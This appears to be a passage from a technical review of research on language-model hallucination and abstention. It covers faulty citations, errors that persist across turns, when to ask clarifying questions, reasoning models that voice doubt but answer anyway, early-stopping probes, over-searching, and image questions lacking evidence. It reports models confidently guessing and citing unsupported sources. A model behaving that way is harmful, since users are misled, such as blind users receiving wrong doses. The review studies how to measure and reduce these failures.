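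Search mainly reduced invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Claims that the source did not support remained common, at 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, which probably explains some of the gap between them.

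A true claim can fail because it carries the wrong citation, so a failure rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates labelled just over 120 claims from ten research answers, and the judge agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%.

### Errors that return in later turns

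Failure rates rose over the three turns in the domains that required citations. Fan, Delsad and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. This shows directly that some errors persist, but persistent errors may not account for the whole rise. Follow-up questions can require finer details than the opening question, and a simulated user who has just read about an invented court case may ask for more about it. Replacing the false references with real ones before the second turn would show how much of the rise they cause.

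In programming conversations, the rate fell from turn to turn. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up. A conversation can therefore get longer without becoming less reliable if each turn makes the task smaller.

The researchers also asked 350 short questions, some about obscure works of art and little-cited papers and others about works they had made up. The models abstained more often on the invented works and guessed more often on the real ones, probably because the training text contains a little information about the real works, enough to prompt a guess, and none about the invented ones. Models also abstained far more on these short questions than in long answers, where they can avoid mentioning a fact they don't know, and where a single unsupported sentence is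 easy to overlook among sound ones.

### More reasoning and longer answers

Reasoning can reduce errors by letting a model check a claim before including it. It can also turn up more material, and the model may put that material in the answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues varied the reasoning effort on the legal questions. The number of failed claims here follows from their rates:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Sources cited | Claims checked | Failure rate | Failed claims |
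|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 647 | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 798 | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 882 | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 920 | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 734 | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 895 | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 1,073 | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

For GPT-5.2, some reasoning was clearly better than none, but medium effort did worse than low. For Opus 4.5, the failure rate barely changed, but the number of failed claims rose by 19% because there were more claims. The judge checked at most five claims per answer, so these counts probably understate the growth. A user who has to verify every citation would notice the number of failures more than the rate.

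Laban and colleagues saw something similar in their conversations, where the reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer than the other models'. An operator can limit the damage by asking for short answers or by filtering out unsupported claims afterwards.

The threshold rule also applies to single claims. At a penalty of 9, an extra claim that would earn a full point if true is worth adding only when it is more than 90% likely to be true. Many extra claims would earn less. A detail the user did not ask for and will not use earns almost nothing if true but can still do harm if false, so it needs to be closer to certain than the answer itself.

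### When a question is worth a turn

Answering before the user has given enough detail risks an error that stays in the conversation, while abstaining leaves the user without an answer. Asking for the missing detail can avoid both problems, but it adds a turn.

The expected-value rule extends to this choice. Let p be the probability that an immediate answer is correct, and q the probability once the user has supplied the detail. Let u be the probability that the user replies at all, and d the cost of the extra turn in points. With the usual payoffs, the average scores are:

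- answering now: (1 + λ)p − λ
- asking first: u × max(0, (1 + λ)q − λ) − d
- abstaining: 0

The "max" is there because the system can still abstain after receiving the reply. If its chance of being right depends on the reply, the designer should average that term over the possible replies.

A customer asks whether she can return her headphones but doesn't say whether she has opened them. Suppose 70% of such customers have not, so "yes" is right with p = 0.7. If the chatbot asks and she replies, its answer is right 98% of the time. One customer in five leaves without replying, so u = 0.8. The extra turn costs 50 cents, or 0.1 points at the shop's penalty of 9, where a point was worth $5.

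| Penalty λ | Answer now | Ask first | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 | Ask |
| 9 | −2.00 | 0.54 | 0 | Ask |
| 49 | −14.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Abstain |

When errors carry no penalty, guessing does slightly better than asking, because asking loses a fifth of the customers. At a penalty of 49, the threshold is 98%, so the chatbot only breaks even after a complete reply and gains nothing by asking. Asking is best between these extremes, and the shop's own penalty falls in that range.

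If every user replies and the system would answer either way, asking is better than answering immediately when (1 + λ)(q − p) is greater than d. At λ = 9 and d = 0.1, this means asking is better if it raises the chance of being right by more than one percentage point. Asking is worth considerably less if some users leave without replying. With p = 0.97, an immediate answer scores 0.70, while asking in the example above still scores only 0.54. A question whose reply would not change the answer, such as what colour the headphones are, has no value at any penalty.

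Sometimes the chatbot can avoid choosing between guessing and asking by giving a conditional answer, such as "You can return the headphones only if you haven't opened them." This needs no extra turn, so users don't leave before getting an answer. It works when there are only a few possibilities and the user can tell which one applies. With five missing details, the conditions multiply and the answer becomes too long.

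The calculation for answering now also leaves out the harm an early error does later. GPT-4o's 14-point loss after a complete restatement is a rough guide to its size. If an early answer lowers the chance of a correct final answer by 14 percentage points, the expected score falls by another 0.28 at λ = 1 and 1.4 at λ = 9, assuming the system gives a final answer with or without the early one. The 14-point loss was measured on other tasks and may have other causes, so an operator should measure the loss on its own system.

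Asking a clarifying question has a similar hidden drawback, because it spreads the request over two messages, and two were enough to make GPT-4o unreliable. The model was free to guess in its first reply in those conversations, so the loss of reliability could be smaller when that reply is only a question. Software around the model can also combine the original request and the user's answer in a fresh prompt, which Laban and colleagues advise users to do by hand.

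The older models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, recognized that details were missing in only about a third of the incomplete problems. A model that recognizes a gap must still ask for the detail that matters. Laban and colleagues designed their simulated users to keep supplying details, so their results can't show how people respond. In the headphones example, asking beats answering at λ = 0 if at least 82% of customers reply. At λ = 9, asking beats abstaining if at least 13% reply, so when errors are serious, it can be worth asking even fairly impatient customers.

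## Multi-step reasoning: when to stop

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which can delay the user more than the extra turn a clarifying question requires. If it writes 4,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, the user waits 80 seconds before the answer begins.

The system can abstain before, during or after its reasoning trace. Abstaining before the trace uses almost no compute, but the system must decide from the question alone. After the trace, it has the most evidence but has already used the compute. During the trace, it can compare its chance of success, given the reasoning so far, with the value of abstaining.

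### How reasoning training affects abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models that reason at length identify unanswerable questions less often. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. A question may be unanswerable because its answer is unknown, may have changed since training or depends on personal opinion, or because the question has a false premise, lacks necessary facts or is unclear in its intention. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the dog's owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers made new unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of existing problems.

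Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. It counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions, which is a fairly lenient standard. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all now old. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with key details missing. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

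Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on to isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, where they gave more correct answers. Raising the reasoning limit for one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens further improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or worse. For o1, more reasoning had mixed effects.

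The 24% figure rests on only two pairs of models, and both reasoning models were trained to imitate another model's traces. Tülu 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training, provides separate evidence. Its abstention mostly improved during fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct results. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, but the last stage also used different training data, so the reward may not be the only cause.

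A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in unwarranted abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt improves the underlying reasoning about uncertainty, but this may not matter much to an operator who only needs fewer unsupported answers.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Besides the school problems with a number removed, Fan and colleagues built three sets of broken problems. One has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" Another has 300 elementary problems whose questions do not match their stories, such as a story about cookies followed by a question about pencils. The last has a few dozen competition problems, each missing a premise. The table gives the average response length in tokens and the abstention rate.

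| Model | Undefined formulas | Mismatched questions | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 338; 70.0% | 122; 96.3% | 487; 15.4% |
| o1 | 1,123; 78.0% | 581; 99.0% | 4,189; 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,757; 6.0% | 1,996; 84.3% | 7,268; 3.8% |

All three models did well when the question had nothing to do with the story, and badly when finding what was missing took real mathematics. R1's result on the formulas is harder to excuse, because it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2 when asked for the value of *a* with no other information.

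On the school problems, 95.5% of R1's traces contained doubts that the question was solvable, on average by the second step, yet R1 seldom abstained. Instead, it went back over the question and tried guesses. The word "alternatively" appeared about 17 times per broken problem and fewer than twice per intact one.

A model can pick up this habit from a few examples. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, on 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas. It then wrote much longer responses to school problems, especially unanswerable ones, and abstained less often.

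Passing doubt is weak evidence that a model has recognized a gap in the information it was given, since a careful solver may also doubt a sound problem. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test that required the reasoning trace to identify missing or ambiguous information explicitly. A 14-billion-parameter version of R1 did so on 45.3% of unanswerable questions and abstained on 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models missed about half the gaps and answered anyway in most of the cases where they had found one.

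### Evidence from 2026 models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compared newer open reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with versions not trained for reasoning. The reasoning models still abstained less reliably, even though the prompt told them that information might be missing and to stop if it was. They needed no more than about the first quarter of a trace to identify what was missing. The study also gave similar questions to people, and the 83 who passed its attention checks spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

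The most recent results for frontier models come from Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. They tested eight models, all at high reasoning effort. The table shows five of them, and the values in its middle column are estimated from the published scores.

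| Model | Abstained, right option present | Correct when it answered, right option present | Abstained, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 92% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 68% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 70% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 59% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 58% | 2.1% |

Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, which seems too strict in Astra's case. Astra was right on 92% of the questions it answered, so many of its abstentions may have replaced wrong answers. Sol's behaviour is harder to defend because it found the right option 58% of the time when that option was present, far above the 25% expected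 from guessing, but almost never rejected all the options when the right one was missing.

These questions have answers in the source papers, and a model that hasn't learned the finding can't detect that the finding is missing from the list. No expert checked the questions. The test therefore shows large differences in caution among current models, but not whether they would detect a missing premise in a mathematics problem or whether less reasoning would have helped.

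### Judging the question before solving it

Gu and colleagues trained models with a method called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model first briefly audits the information supplied and labels the question answerable or unanswerable. If it chooses "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

The models first imitated 1,091 examples of this format, then went through reinforcement learning. The main reward gave 1 for solving an answerable question or abstaining on an unanswerable one, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. Further rewards required the final reply to match the label and slightly favoured shorter traces when the model wrongly answered an unanswerable question. The researchers compared this training with simply instructing a model to check for missing information first.

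| Model and method | Noticed gap | Abstained | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions answered | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 | 100% | 91.8% |
| R1 14B, instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| R1 14B, trained | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 100% | 97.5% |
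| Qwen3-30B, instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 94.7% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. R1 also detected far more gaps, but Qwen detected no more than it did with the instruction, so it still missed more than a quarter of them. The instruction alone produced most of Qwen's improvement without training.

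Training made both models abstain on some answerable questions, despite the −1 for doing so. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the error penalty λ and on how many questions are unanswerable. If the last two columns are shares of all answerable questions, the trained R1 gave 5 fewer correct answers and 2.6 fewer wrong ones per 100. At λ = 1, it therefore loses 2.4 points per 100 answerable questions but gains about 70 per 100 unanswerable ones, so it scores higher overall if more than about one question in 30 is unanswerable. At penalties above about 2, it scores higher even if every question has an answer.

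*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* lets the model begin solving but rewards it for stopping once it finds a gap. If a trace has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

A model that finds the gap in sentence 10 of its reasoning receives a reward of 0.625 if it abstains after sentence 40 and about 0.92 if it abstains after sentence 12. A model could also raise its reward by waiting longer to mention the gap, but the four models tested did not do this. With this reward, their average trace on unanswerable questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591. A plain length penalty cut the average to 243 but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for this reward. The plain penalty probably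 lowers accuracy more because it also discourages reasoning that solvable problems need.

### Stopping partway through

Some failures become predictable only after the model has chosen an approach, so Davidov and colleagues let it abstain at any token. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed r between 0 and 1 for abstaining, where r represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to a person. Let V be the probability that the finished answer will be correct, given the question and everything written so far. The model abstains as soon as V falls below r.

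This is the familiar threshold rule applied at every token, with r equal to the confidence threshold t for the penalty λ.

To estimate V, Davidov and colleagues had the model finish many traces, marked each final answer right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict that mark from the model's internal activity at every token. If 30 of 100 traces that look alike at some point end correctly, the best prediction there is 0.3, so the probe learns to estimate V. Checking whether the model's current intermediate answer is right would be less useful, because the model may still change it.

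Suppose a full trace would take 4,000 tokens, and the estimate is 0.6 at the start, 0.55 after 500 tokens, 0.35 after 1,000 and 0.1 after 1,500. The last column shows the gain, in the usual points, over finishing the trace and giving the answer.

| Penalty λ | Abstention reward r | The system stops | Tokens saved | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | after 1,500 tokens, at V = 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.125 |
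| 1 | 0.50 | after 1,000 tokens, at V = 0.35 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | before starting, at V = 0.6 | 4,000 | 0.60 |

At a penalty of 1, a system that decides only at the start sees 0.6, goes ahead and never reconsiders.

If an accurate estimate falls in some traces, it must rise in others. Suppose V starts at 0.6 on 80 problems and, halfway through, has fallen to 0.1 on 30 of them and risen to 0.9 on the other 50. A system that decides only at the start answers all 80, gets 48 right and 32 wrong, and scores 16 points at λ = 1. One that checks again halfway abandons the 30, gets 45 of the other 50 right and scores 40. It also saves 30 half-traces, or 19% of all the tokens, but loses three problems that it would have solved.

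The general proof follows the same reasoning. Both systems make the same decision at the start. After that, they differ only when continuing is worth less than r, in which case the system that keeps checking stops and receives r instead. If V is accurate, that system never does worse on average, and it does strictly better if V ever falls below r after a start that looked good enough.

The proof doesn't cover every system that checks once at a later point, because a trace can recover. Suppose r is 0.5 and V is 0.45, but the next few steps will reveal whether an approach works, taking V to either 0.9 or 0 with equal probability. The rule stops now and earns 0.5. Waiting and then choosing earns 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.7. Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting, and their guarantee against a fixed later check subtracts it. The rule also has no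 explicit penalty for generating tokens. An operator could add one by stopping when V minus the penalty for finishing falls below r, which would favor stopping earlier rather than waiting.

In the experiments, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. The alternatives made their decision at the start or at a fixed early point, token 20 or 100. At every abstention rate, checking throughout produced the most accurate remaining answers. The gap was largest on the competition problems with 90% abstention:

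| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best alternative | Checking throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

On average, the system stopped in the first half of the reasoning trace. At 10% abstention, it saved 63–86% as many tokens as a system that decided at the start whether to abstain, and at 90% abstention, it saved 92–95% as many. A probe trained on the school problems worked almost as well on the competition problems.

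The fixed checkpoints came so early that they were a weak test of checking only once, and the researchers acknowledge choosing them arbitrarily. A filter that reads the finished trace might select answers even better, but it would save no tokens. Both models are small and old, and the experiments did not include problems with missing premises.

### Counting expressions of doubt

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use the expressions of doubt that models generate but don't act on. They compared reasoning traces on intact and broken school problems and extracted 102 phrases typical of traces on the broken ones, such as "impossible to determine". Their program counts these phrases as the model generates text and checks every 250 tokens whether there are too many.

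The operator sets the threshold using only solvable problems. At every checkpoint in a calibration trace, the program divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and it keeps the highest value from each trace. With 99 traces and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maxima. A new solvable problem from the same source has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at one or more checkpoints, by the same exchangeability argument as in conformal risk control.

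Under a second rule, the program checks whether the phrases are arriving faster than usual. Suppose the average gap between phrases is 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 200. The expected count after 1,000 tokens is then 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A count of 12 would be more than three standard deviations too high, so the program would stop. This rule relies on an approximation and has no exact guarantee.

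The researchers calibrated both rules on GSM8K and tested them on four problem sets with 12 reasoning models. The table compares the first rule with a simple length limit.

| Test problems | Solvable problems stopped, by phrases | Broken problems stopped, by phrases | Solvable problems stopped, by length | Broken problems stopped, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 70.9% | 4.5% | 32.2% |
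| UMWP | 5.5% | 48.7% | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Fan and colleagues' problems | 3.2% | 73.4% | 20.7% | 61.5% |
| MMLU mathematics | 2.6% | 75.3% | 12.9% | 39.9% |

Counting phrases saved 41–70% of the tokens on broken problems. This method did worst on UMWP because many of its traces ended before the first checkpoint. The length limit failed on the last two sets because their solvable problems also need long traces.

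A probe trained to recognize broken problems caught more of them on most sets, but on the last two sets it also stopped the two 14-billion-parameter models on 31–41% of the solvable problems. Davidov and colleagues' probe transferred successfully, but it predicted whether an answer would be right, and they judged it by the accuracy of the remaining answers. That accuracy depends mainly on ranking traces in the right order, whereas a fixed limit on false stops also requires the scores to keep the same scale on new problems.

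The phrase counter works without access to the model's internals, but it needs the text of the trace, which some providers do not show in full. It also can't detect a gap that isn't stated in the trace.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

A model with a search tool can also keep searching on a question it has no hope of answering. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define over-searching as continuing to search after more searches stop improving the results. They look for it in averages over many questions, because a single answer may become right or wrong by luck as the model retrieves more documents.

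Their test set has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with the two halves matched for length and topic. One pair asks for the capital of "Georgia" and the capital of the country of Georgia. They measure efficiency as tokens per correct response, where abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct:

total cost of all questions ÷ number of correct responses

Resource use for each question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. A model that writes 300 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches three times has a total of 2,800. The measure treats a wrong answer and a needless abstention alike, so it suits operators who are mainly concerned with spending better than those who are mainly concerned with errors.

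Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The cost per correct response doubled, from 382 to 765. Most of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average. The evidence that search increases cost is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces abstention.

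As the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention kept declining and the cost kept rising. In a separate test, raising its reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the cost per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, but changed accuracy and abstention by only about one point each. For most models, answering an unanswerable question had the highest cost, because they searched repeatedly and still ended up wrong.

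Search results encourage this because few documents state that something is unknown, so a model may treat the lack of an answer as a reason to search again. Six models abstained on 89–99% of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved evidence indicated that there was no answer, but on 16–20% when all of it seemed to support one. These groups of questions occurred naturally, so they may also have differed in difficulty.

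Simple changes helped these six models:

| Change | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Assess the question first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents saying there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

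Showing the models examples increased abstention by 13 points, lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and made correct responses a fifth shorter. The models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### Solvable problems that early stopping abandons

The accuracy of the remaining answers doesn't measure how many correct answers a system lost by abstaining, but Davidov and colleagues' figures allow an estimate. On 100 competition problems, Phi-3-mini would solve 16 if it finished every trace. With 90% abstention it gives ten answers, about six of them right, so it abandons about ten of the 16 problems it could have solved. Qwen abandons about 34 of the 43 it could have solved.

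Those losses can still be worth accepting. The 90 traces that Phi-3-mini abandons contain about ten right answers and 80 wrong ones, so dropping them raises the score at any penalty above about 0.12. On GSM8K, where the problems are easy, four or five of every ten traces abandoned at 10% abstention would have ended correctly, so stopping them is worthwhile only if the penalty is around 1 or higher.

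An estimator can also fail to distinguish hard problems from impossible ones. A probe trained on right and wrong answers gives a low score both to a problem the model rarely solves and to one with a missing number. Stopping may be correct in both cases, but what to do next differs. Reinforced Hesitation's cascade, which passes a puzzle to another model when one abstains, suits the hard problem but would waste several more traces on the incomplete one.

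The phrase counter is a more direct test for missing information, but a model struggling with a complete problem may also write that the answer is impossible to determine. A 5% limit on false stops is an average over all solvable problems, so most of the false stops could still occur on the hardest ones, where users most need help. An operator can check by letting a random sample of traces that would have been stopped run to the end and recording how many reach the right answer, separately for easy and hard problems.

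## Questions about images and documents

A written problem with a missing premise stays incomplete however long the model reasons. A photograph can also lack information needed to answer a question, often because a detail exists but can't be seen clearly. A label may face away from the camera, be covered by a thumb, or be too blurred to read. Because the rest of the picture looks complete, a model can easily fill the gap with what such pictures usually show. Text can also contradict an image, as when a caption gives a different figure from the chart above it.

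### Answering from what is usual

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested whether models count what they see. They had an image generator produce ordinary pictures, such as a cat with one tail, and then edit each one to show an unusual number of some part. Most of the counts were small, to keep the counting itself easy. On 554 pairs of pictures, 16 models with reasoning switched off averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary versions and 49.5% on the edited ones. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number. Majority votes among 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds, were 98.9% and 97.5% accurate, respectively, though one person alone would probably do slightly worse.

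High accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't show that a model's answers come from the pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of the 16 models on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) had found the same weakness with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged puma is an animal with four legs. The models it tested were right about every original picture but only 25% of the altered ones.

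The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When the edit removed a part, they gave the usual number about 65% of the time, compared with 22–36% when it added parts. Writing "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that recognizing the subject in the picture triggers the error. Blurring everything except the counted parts and warning the models that some pictures had been altered each raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Letting four of the models reason first raised it by 3.8 points.

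A model should count in response to these pictures rather than abstain. Checking whether its samples agree may not catch the errors, since a model can give the usual number every time. A probe may work better, because Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' internal activity partly contained the evidence for the right count.

### Photographs by people who cannot check the answer

In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from 31,173 questions that blind people had asked by taking a photograph with a phone app and recording a spoken question about it. The researchers removed questions that might identify someone, then paid online workers to write ten answers to each remaining question. A worker could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half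 the workers gave one of these replies. People had asked what type of pills they were holding, when a product expired and what temperature an oven was set to. They couldn't see that blur, bad lighting or a finger over the lens had spoiled the picture.

The two labels call for different remedies. An assistant should ask the user to retake the photograph with the light on if the picture is too dark, but to photograph the other side of the carton if the expiry date isn't in view.

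Many blind users cannot check a doubtful answer by reading the label themselves. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o, now an old model, in their daily lives for two weeks in late 2024. The app first described each photograph in one sentence, and 91.8% of these descriptions contained no invented details. It did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and abstaining on 10.8%. Among replies about text and graphics, 34.6% contained at least one hallucination, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

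The participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Low ratings typically came from people who had some idea of the right answer or soon discovered it, like the passenger who received the wrong seat number on a plane. Errors that nobody noticed did not affect the ratings. This is a serious problem for methods like ExAUL, which adjust the threshold according to users' ratings, because users may give a thumbs up to a wrong dose that is stated confidently.

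Another approach is to show users where several generated descriptions of the same picture disagree. According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), this makes blind and low-vision users more sceptical of the descriptions. Comparing descriptions can't reveal an error that they all share.

### The first scores for abstention on images

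Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought the reject option to questions about images. Their score, effective reliability, gives each question

- the answer's accuracy, if the model answers and is at least partly right;
- −c, if the model answers and is entirely wrong;
- 0, if it abstains.

The penalty c is the same as λ in earlier sections. Accuracy depends on how many of ten people gave the same answer as the model. The model earns 1 point if four or more did, 0.9 if three did, 0.6 if two did and 0.3 if one did. If the model abstains on exactly the questions it would get entirely wrong, its effective reliability equals its ordinary accuracy.

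Under this scoring, with a penalty of 100, an answer that one person gave earns 0.3 points, while an answer that nobody gave loses 100. A few careless labels could therefore distort the results. Whitehead and colleagues checked the penalized answers by hand and found that the vast majority were wrong.

They compared three ways to decide when to abstain. The simplest uses the probability the model gives to its answer. The second calibrates these probabilities first. The third uses a selector, a small network that reads the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer, and predicts the answer's accuracy. These are the results for their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, which scored 70% when it answered everything:

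| Method | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 10 | Score, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | – | – | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |
| Answer probability | 6.8% | 34.1% | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Calibrated probability | 12.4% | 36.0% | 55.0 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| Selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Perfect selection | 65.7% | 71.9% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

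These scores are dated, since the models chose from a fixed list of answers and current ones are far more capable. But they show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to performance at a strict risk limit. A model that was right 70% of the time could answer fewer than one question in six at 1% risk, even with the best method. The selector also had to consider the image and question together, because a clear photograph and a sensible question can still be a poor match. When the selector used only one of them, the model could answer almost no questions at 1% risk.

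### Taking the evidence away

VizWiz contains natural failures, but it doesn't show how a model would have answered the same question with a good picture. In April 2026, *Knowing When Not to Answer* introduced MM-AQA, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions are made from answerable ones. It has 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. The benchmark takes 553 of its questions from MMMU, a set of university-level problems with figures, and the other 1,526 are about long documents.

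The researchers used 22 kinds of alteration and chose among them based on where the answer was. If a problem depended on its figure, they could cover the figure with black rectangles, blur it or darken it. Otherwise, they could rewrite the question to mention something absent or allow several answers. In documents, they hid pages, erased or changed numbers, added a note that contradicted the text, or changed the question to ask about a year the document didn't cover.

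Two vision-language models then checked each altered question. If both could still answer it with a justification, the researchers discarded it or tried another alteration. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. Three people checked a sample of 400 questions and confirmed that 98% of the accepted ones were unanswerable. The paper acknowledges that the checking models came from the same family as some of the models it later tested. This could make the test too easy for those models, because the check removed unanswerable questions that related models confidently answered.

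The tested models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-32B-VL. Each worked alone and with a verifier, which was a second call to the same model. The verifier received the question, the evidence and the proposed answer, and could approve the answer or replace it with "I don't know". Its instructions told it to look for flaws and that a wrong approval was worse than abstaining. In another version, it could also send the answer back for revision, with up to three rounds in all. These are results for the MMMU part, where an abstention on an answerable question counts as a failure:

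| System | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude alone, basic prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude alone, severe warning about errors | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude alone, told to assess the evidence first | 64.3% | 62.8% |
| Claude with verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% |
| Claude with verifier, up to three rounds | 39.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 alone, basic prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% |
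| GPT-5 with verifier | 53.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 with verifier, up to three rounds | 59.1% | 45.8% |

The verifier lowered Claude's accuracy from 60.7% to 38.2%, but this drop overstates the harm because the verifier also prevented wrong answers. The published rates imply that it led to about 67 fewer right answers and about 83 fewer wrong ones on the 300 answerable questions, and about 207 fewer unsupported answers on the 253 unanswerable ones. Across the whole set, the verifier therefore raises the score if the penalty for each wrong or unsupported answer is above about 0.23. On the answerable questions alone, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.8.

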